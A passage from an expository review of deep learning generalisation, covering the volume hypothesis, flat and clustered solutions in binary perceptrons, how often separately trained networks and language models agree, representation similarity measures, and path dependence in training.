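The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose a network has 100,000 binary weights, but setting 1,000 of them correctly produces the right function whatever the others are. Then q is at least $2^{-1000}$, and with 50,000 examples and p = 0.05 the error is at most 1.4%. If all 100,000 weights had to be right, the bound would be about 139%, which is useless. The argument therefore works only if the correct function is simple enough that most of the weights don't matter. Buzaglo and colleagues study such a case, in which the correct labels come from a narrow "teacher" network.

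For real photographs, nobody knows q, and the network may be unable to represent any function that is right on every image. The bound also doesn't compare random sampling with SGD, so it could hold even if SGD needed far fewer examples to reach the same accuracy, as it did in the experiments with small training sets. Pakman and colleagues also cite *Do neural networks need gradient descent to generalize?* (2025), by Alexander and colleagues, as a theoretical study of a simplified version of the volume hypothesis.

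### Isolated solutions and dense clusters

Even a perfect count of all the networks that fit the data might not predict which ones training finds. Statistical physicists discovered this difficulty in perceptrons with binary weights, which classify an input x by the sign of

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n$$

where each weight is 1 or −1. Huang and Deng report that such problems can have many isolated solutions, but that the solutions easiest for stochastic algorithms to reach can form dense clusters. Around an isolated solution, every nearby setting of the weights makes errors. In a dense cluster, an enormous number of solutions lie close together.

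Baldassi and colleagues measured this with a quantity called local entropy, which for a setting w and a distance d is

$$\ln\big(\text{number of solutions that differ from } w \text{ in at most } d \text{ weights}\big)$$

It is zero at a solution with no others within that distance and large inside a cluster. They studied the clusters using large-deviation theory, the mathematics of atypical cases.

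The effect on a counting argument depends on how many solutions of each kind there are. Suppose that a perceptron with 1,000 weights has $10^{100}$ isolated solutions and $10^{60}$ in clusters. Guess and check would find a clustered solution about once in every $10^{40}$ successes. But an algorithm that changes a few weights at a time, and keeps changes that reduce the errors, might almost always find a clustered one. Many settings near a cluster make few errors and can lead the algorithm towards it, whereas settings near an isolated solution may make as many errors as settings far from it.

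In such a landscape, training favours broad regions even though they contain almost none of the solutions. This contradicts the volume hypothesis as an explanation of where training ends, but supports the separate claim that training favours flat regions.

The result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary networks. If a network with continuous weights classifies every training example correctly with a positive margin, it still does so after a small enough change to its weights, so its solution is never isolated. But the networks that Pakman and colleagues counted have binary weights, and their count treats an isolated solution the same as one in a cluster. Part of the gap they found might arise because gradient descent reaches clusters that a random draw would miss. Measuring the local entropy around networks found by gradient descent and around randomly drawn ones would test this.

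## 2019 to 2026: whether separate runs learn the same function

The comparisons of SGD with random sampling mostly measured accuracy, which doesn't show that separate runs learn the same function. Researchers test this by training the same network many times and comparing the runs' predictions on each input.

### What each account predicts

Flatness alone predicts very little about whether separate runs learn the same function. If training always ends at flat minima, and flat minima generalise, separate runs should reach similarly flat minima and perhaps similar accuracy, but they could still make different mistakes.

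Even two equally flat solutions in the same basin can compute different functions. Take a linear model that predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and give it one training example, the input (1, 0) with the target 1. The squared error is

$$L(w_1,w_2)=(w_1-1)^2$$

The loss surface is a single convex valley, so no barrier separates any two solutions, and the curvature is the same at all of them. The second weight does not affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. Two runs that start with $w_2=3$ and $w_2=-3$ both fit the training example perfectly, but for the new input (0, 1) they predict 3 and −3 respectively.

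The volume hypothesis makes a more definite prediction. If training picks function i with probability $p_i$, two independent runs pick the same function with probability

$$p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2+\dots$$

Suppose each training run samples a function with probability proportional to its volume in parameter space. If 1,000 functions have equal volume, the chance that two independent runs learn the same function is 1 in 1,000. If one function has half the volume and 500 others share the rest equally, the chance is about 1 in 4. Frequent agreement between runs therefore requires a few functions to hold most of the volume.

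In Mingard and colleagues' main experiment, a few tens of lists of answers to 100 test images accounted for 90% of the probability. The chance that two runs give the same list is the sum of the lists' squared probabilities. If there were 30 such lists, this sum would be at least $0.9^2/30=0.027$, so two runs would match on all 100 images at least 2.7% of the time. Exact matches would be rarer with more test images, because runs that agree on the first 100 could differ on the others.

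Functional agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, is a more practical measure. If a share $q_k$ of the parameter volume that fits the training data gives answer k for some input, two random draws from that volume agree on the input with probability $q_1^2+q_2^2+\dots$. Sampling by volume therefore predicts that agreement will vary across inputs, depending on how tightly the training data constrain the answer.

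Accuracy also limits disagreement, whatever the geometry of the loss landscape. Where two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so two classifiers with 2% test error can disagree on at most 4% of test inputs. High agreement on ordinary test data is therefore weak evidence for any particular theory. The limit doesn't apply to inputs unlike the test data. For example, two networks with 2% test error could disagree on every photograph taken at night if the test set has none.

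### Ordinary test images

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared the predictions of separate runs to explain why ensembles work. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random initial weights. Averaging would not help if every run learned the same function.

Fort and colleagues trained three types of network on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%. Copies saved at different points in one run mostly agreed in their predictions. Networks from separate runs disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles. They also made new networks by changing the weights of a finished one, for instance by moving along random directions. These could lie quite far from the original in weight space but still made similar predictions.

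Less accurate networks have more room to disagree, so Fort and colleagues worked out how much disagreement to expect if two networks' mistakes were unrelated. For accuracies a and a* and C classes, it is

$$a(1-a^*)+a^*(1-a)+(1-a)(1-a^*)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

The first two terms cover inputs that only one network gets right, and the third covers inputs that both get wrong in different ways. With ten classes and 90% accuracy, the predicted disagreement is 18.9%. Separate runs disagreed less than the formula predicts, but they combined accuracy and disagreement better than the altered copies did. Their advantage was larger on harder problems and with more powerful networks, including a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

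Fort and colleagues then built a curved low-loss path between two runs. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along it, but the predictions changed. Finding that runs lie in one connected low-loss region therefore doesn't show that they compute the same function. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, still explains the success of ensembles by saying that runs from different seeds end in separate basins. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run.)

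### The same easy and hard examples

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found evidence that separate runs learn similar functions. They trained collections of networks, such as 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and recorded what share of the copies classified each image correctly. Throughout training, nearly all the copies were right about some images and nearly all were wrong about others. If the copies had learned independently, the shares would have clustered around the average accuracy. The copies also learned to classify the images correctly in much the same order.

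These findings are compatible, because Fort and colleagues compared separate runs with copies from a single run, while Hacohen and colleagues compared them with networks that make unrelated mistakes. With two classes and 90% accuracy, the possibilities include:

| How the mistakes are spread | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|
| Each run gets every image wrong with probability 10% | 18% |
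| All runs get 80% of the images right, and each has an even chance on the other 20% | 10% |
| All runs get the same 90% right and the same 10% wrong | 0% |

Real networks fall between the first row and the last. They largely agree on which images are easy, but their answers vary on the uncertain ones.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, measured this variation on a much larger scale. He trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 for 0, 4, 16 or 64 epochs, with 60,000 runs for each length. After 64 epochs, average test accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 percentage points apart.

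Almost all of that spread came from chance in which images were in the test set. Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The network that did best on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02%. He estimated that on an unlimited supply of similar images, the variance in accuracy would be about 20 times smaller than on the test set, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

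He also found that, once one knows how often runs get each image right, mistakes on different images are nearly independent. For instance, 36.2% of the networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7% another. Independence predicts that 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, independence also predicts that the variance of the test error over n images is

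$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

This gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 he observed. After only 4 epochs, the predicted value was 0.22 and the observed value was 0.56, so short runs did differ in quality.

Jordan's result is evidence against runs falling into a few sharply different kinds of solution, at least for this network and ordinary images. Suppose half of all runs had learned one strategy and half another, and that 70% of the first group and 30% of the second classified each of two images correctly. Each image would be right in half of all runs, but 29% of runs would get both right, instead of the 25% expected from independence. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by more than two percentage points. The test could have missed smaller differences between groups.

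Other researchers had observed that two runs disagree about as often as either is wrong. Jordan connects this to a property called calibration. With two classes, suppose that a share q of runs puts an image in the first class, and that a share q of all such images really belongs there. Then a run is wrong with probability

$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$$

and two runs disagree with the same probability. Under this condition, 6% error implies about 6% disagreement, half the 12% that accuracy alone would allow.

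Researchers disagree about whether the starting weights or the order of examples affects a network's predictions more. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights did, although order had a larger effect at higher learning rates. On one type of processor, even runs with the same starting weights and batches ended with slightly different predictions. Jordan cites a study that found order more important, and another in which changing a single bit in the starting weights caused as much disagreement as a new seed. He reproduced the single-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. If training amplifies tiny early differences, as Kwok and colleagues found, the source of those differences may not matter much.

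### Data and architecture as causes of agreement

The training data and architecture that separate runs share may explain their agreement better than basins do. Hacohen and colleagues varied both. To vary the data, they split a training set into parts and trained a separate collection of networks on each. The collections learned the shared test images in almost exactly the same order, so the order depends on training on similar examples, not identical ones.

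Changing the architecture also made little difference to the order in which networks learned examples. Stronger networks first learned the examples that weaker ones had learned, then went on to others. Networks with different architectures have different parameter spaces, so they can't share a basin in the ordinary sense. The common order must come from the data or from something the architectures have in common.

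The data alone can't explain the common order, because AdaBoost with simple linear classifiers learned the same images in a different order. Training by SGD doesn't guarantee a common order either. Hacohen and colleagues designed synthetic images that networks learned successfully but in different orders from run to run. The common order also disappeared when they shuffled the labels, so that the networks could only memorise. They found no real dataset with true labels on which the common order was absent.

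Runs that learn images in the same order can agree even if they end in different basins. If an image is easy because it shares simple features with thousands of training images, nearly every run will learn those features early. But agreement on easy images is little evidence of how a network treats inputs for which several features in the training data are equally useful.

### Unusual inputs

The 27 copies of ResNet-50 in Hacohen and colleagues' experiment agreed most on ordinary ImageNet test images and less as images became less like them, though agreement stayed above chance even on images of random pixels. Fort and colleagues also found that separate runs disagreed more on distorted images, and that the gap between separate runs and copies from a single run widened.

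Language tasks show more clearly how the runs differ in what they learned, because researchers can write sentences for which different rules give different answers. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Juneja and colleagues later sorted these copies into basins.

The copies were very consistent on ordinary test sentences. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two copies disagreed on an average of only 6.9% of examples. If their mistakes were unrelated, Fort and colleagues' formula would give a disagreement of about 28% at 84% accuracy with three labels. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on 526, though McCoy and colleagues note that some of those 526 arguably have incorrect labels.

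The next test used sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will conclude that it does. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Across all the pairs designed to catch reliance on shared words, it ranged from 5% to 55%. The copies were reasonably consistent in the five other main categories.

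Ordinary test data can miss such a difference if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose that two rules give the same answer on 999 of every 1,000 ordinary sentence pairs. Two models that follow different rules can then differ in ordinary accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, but on a test made only of the remaining pairs, one could score 100% and the other zero. The training data and the ordinary test score don't determine which rule a model has learned, a problem known as underspecification (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*).

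McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss surface has many local minima equally attractive to the network. Juneja and colleagues tested a version of this idea using the convexity gap, which is the largest loss barrier on any part of the line between two models. This is a stricter measure than the loss barrier between the two models alone. For example, if the loss at five evenly spaced points on the line is 0.40, 0.30, 0.36, 0.30 and 0.40, there is no barrier between the models because the loss never exceeds the 0.40 at the ends, but the convexity gap detects the bump of 0.06 between the two dips.

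Juneja and colleagues grouped the models by convexity gap, using only the loss on ordinary sentences. The larger group used sentence structure, although it also used other shortcuts, while the smaller group ignored word order. A similar split appeared in models trained to recognise duplicate questions, and it predicted which models would handle rearranged words. In a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, models outside the main group were extremely rare.

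Basin and strategy do not match perfectly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) says that sorting the 100 models by basin is "essentially equivalent" to sorting them by performance on the tricky sentences. But Juneja and colleagues report that models near the edge of the better group behave slightly more like the worse group. Averaging the weights of two word-matching models also gave a lower loss on the tricky sentences than either model had, so this basin contains better solutions than training found. And because the two groups also differed somewhat on ordinary sentences, the difference between basins may not be limited to unusual inputs.

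*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports an even larger contrast between familiar and unfamiliar data in speech recognition. Six versions of a speech model differed by only 0.04 percentage points in word error rate on recordings like those used for training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. The version that did best on the familiar recordings did worst on Common Voice. All six started from the same weights, so the differences came from the order of the data and from dropout. Jordan also found substantial variation between runs on unfamiliar data, an exception to his main result. Another exception was the larger version of BERT, whose fine-tuned copies differed in quality even on ordinary sentences.

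### Language models trained from scratch

The BERT copies shared all their pretraining. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new versions of the Pythia language models for *PolyPythias*, to see how much the results of pretraining vary between runs. With the five existing models, this gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their starting weights and in how the training text was divided into batches.

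Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was similar across seeds, apart from two runs at the largest size, in which the training loss had suddenly spiked. To compare individual answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p-c}{1-c}$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance as (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and c is the share expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end. If models choose each of four answers equally often, a kappa of 0.7 means they give the same answer on 77.5% of questions, and a kappa of 0.5 means 62.5%.

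Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar early peak in how closely models trained from different seeds agree on next-token probabilities. The models first became rapidly more alike, then rapidly less alike, and later slowly converged again. The early peak probably occurs because models first learn how common each word is, which hardly depends on the seed, and only later learn to use context.

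The later convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in the smaller ones. It was stronger for frequent words and function words such as "the" than for rarer words that carry more meaning. Larger language models may therefore end up more alike than the small ones in these experiments. But models could agree closely on common words and still differ greatly in the rare cases that reveal which rule each has learned.

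Benchmark averages hide some of this variation. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three models pretrained with different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. These scores don't show how often the models gave the same answer.

Differences between pretraining runs that don't show up in the pretraining loss can affect how well the models generalise after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) compares 266 pretraining seeds on this measure. In one set of 98 fine-tuning runs from seven pretraining seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in scores. Runs from the best seeds all scored at least 0.31, while those from the worst scored at most 0.10. The 89.9% figure may be higher than it would be for randomly chosen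 seeds, because the seven included seeds from both ends of the range.

The models still varied when each was fine-tuned from the point where it reached nearly the same pretraining loss, so an account based only on the final loss can't explain their differences. The experiment also paired the starting weights from one seed with the data order from another. A seed's original performance didn't predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. Performance depended on the combination, and no starting weights or data order were good in general.

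### Similar representations

Two networks may process inputs in similar ways even when some of their answers differ. A common way to compare their hidden layers is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X and Y hold the activity of a layer in each network, with one row per input and one column per unit, after subtracting each unit's average. In its simplest form,

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^{\top}Y\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\;\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

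where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the activities differ only by the order of the units, a rotation or a change of scale.

A high CKA value doesn't guarantee that two networks compute the same function. If they have identical hidden layers but opposite outgoing weights, CKA for the hidden layer is 1 but the outputs are opposite. Kwok and colleagues point out that a high value doesn't guarantee a shared basin either, because reordering a network's units can move its weights to a different point in weight space without changing the similarity.

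Studies of language models generally find that internal structure is similar across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, from the models' hidden layers. The amount of information they could extract changed in much the same way during every run. The information is therefore present in all the models, but they may use it differently to produce an answer.

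*Logic Before Language* (2026) compares three runs with different seeds. The pattern of similarity between layers within each model was nearly the same across runs, with correlations above 0.99. But all three runs began with the same transferred layers, and two models can share this pattern even if the layers of one don't resemble the layers of the other. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports strikingly similar large-scale structure in four models with different seeds, though it examines only one of them closely.

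### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, call training highly path dependent if small changes to it can greatly change the final model's behaviour, including on unfamiliar inputs. In the extreme case, the outcome depends on which internal mechanisms form early, and these vary between runs and survive to the end of training. With low path dependence, runs produce similar models whatever they learn first, and later mechanisms often replace earlier ones.

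The volume hypothesis of generalisation assumes low path dependence, since it predicts the learned function from the share of parameter space that each function fills, not from the steps taken in training. If chance events early in training decide which function a run learns, volume can at best predict how often each function appears across many runs. Hebbar and Hubinger were mainly interested in AI safety, where a check halfway through training is more useful if the property it finds persists to the end.

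They remained mostly undecided about which description fits real training. They also distinguished consistency within a run, where the middle predicts the end, from consistency between runs, where one run predicts another, since one can occur without the other.

Jordan's results suggest that path dependence is low for a well-trained image classifier's accuracy on ordinary images. The results for BERT, the speech model and the 266 pretraining seeds suggest that it is high for behaviour on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. Both can be true of the same network. The BERT copies agreed on 93.1% of ordinary examples, but only some could handle a swapped subject and object.

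There is less evidence about consistency over time. In Juneja and colleagues' experiment with duplicate questions, models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre as training continued, while some word-matching models near the edge drifted towards the better group. For most models, the basin partway through training therefore indicated the final strategy, as high path dependence predicts.

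The Pythia models' answers were less settled early in training. On these questions, a model at step 10,000 agreed with its own final version at a kappa of about 0.5, roughly the same as the agreement between two finished models with different seeds. This may be partly because accuracy was still changing. It fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest.

How long the starting weights influence a network may depend on the training procedure. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), a study of residual networks on CIFAR-10, concludes that starting weights affect final performance only to the extent that the rest of training preserves their influence. It also cites work in which language models kept recognisable traces of their random seed.

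Random seeds test only accidental changes to training, so even if every seed led to the same function, a deliberate change could lead to another. For example, Huang and colleagues reached a much worse network from the same starting weights by adding a term to the loss. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports a less drastic intervention on a task of the kind used to study grokking. From the same starting weights, some ways of ordering the training examples led to a network that generalised, while a fresh random order led to one that only memorised. But when only the seed changed, the same frequency dominated the network's internal code for its inputs every time, even though each seed selected a different set of 300,000 training pairs.
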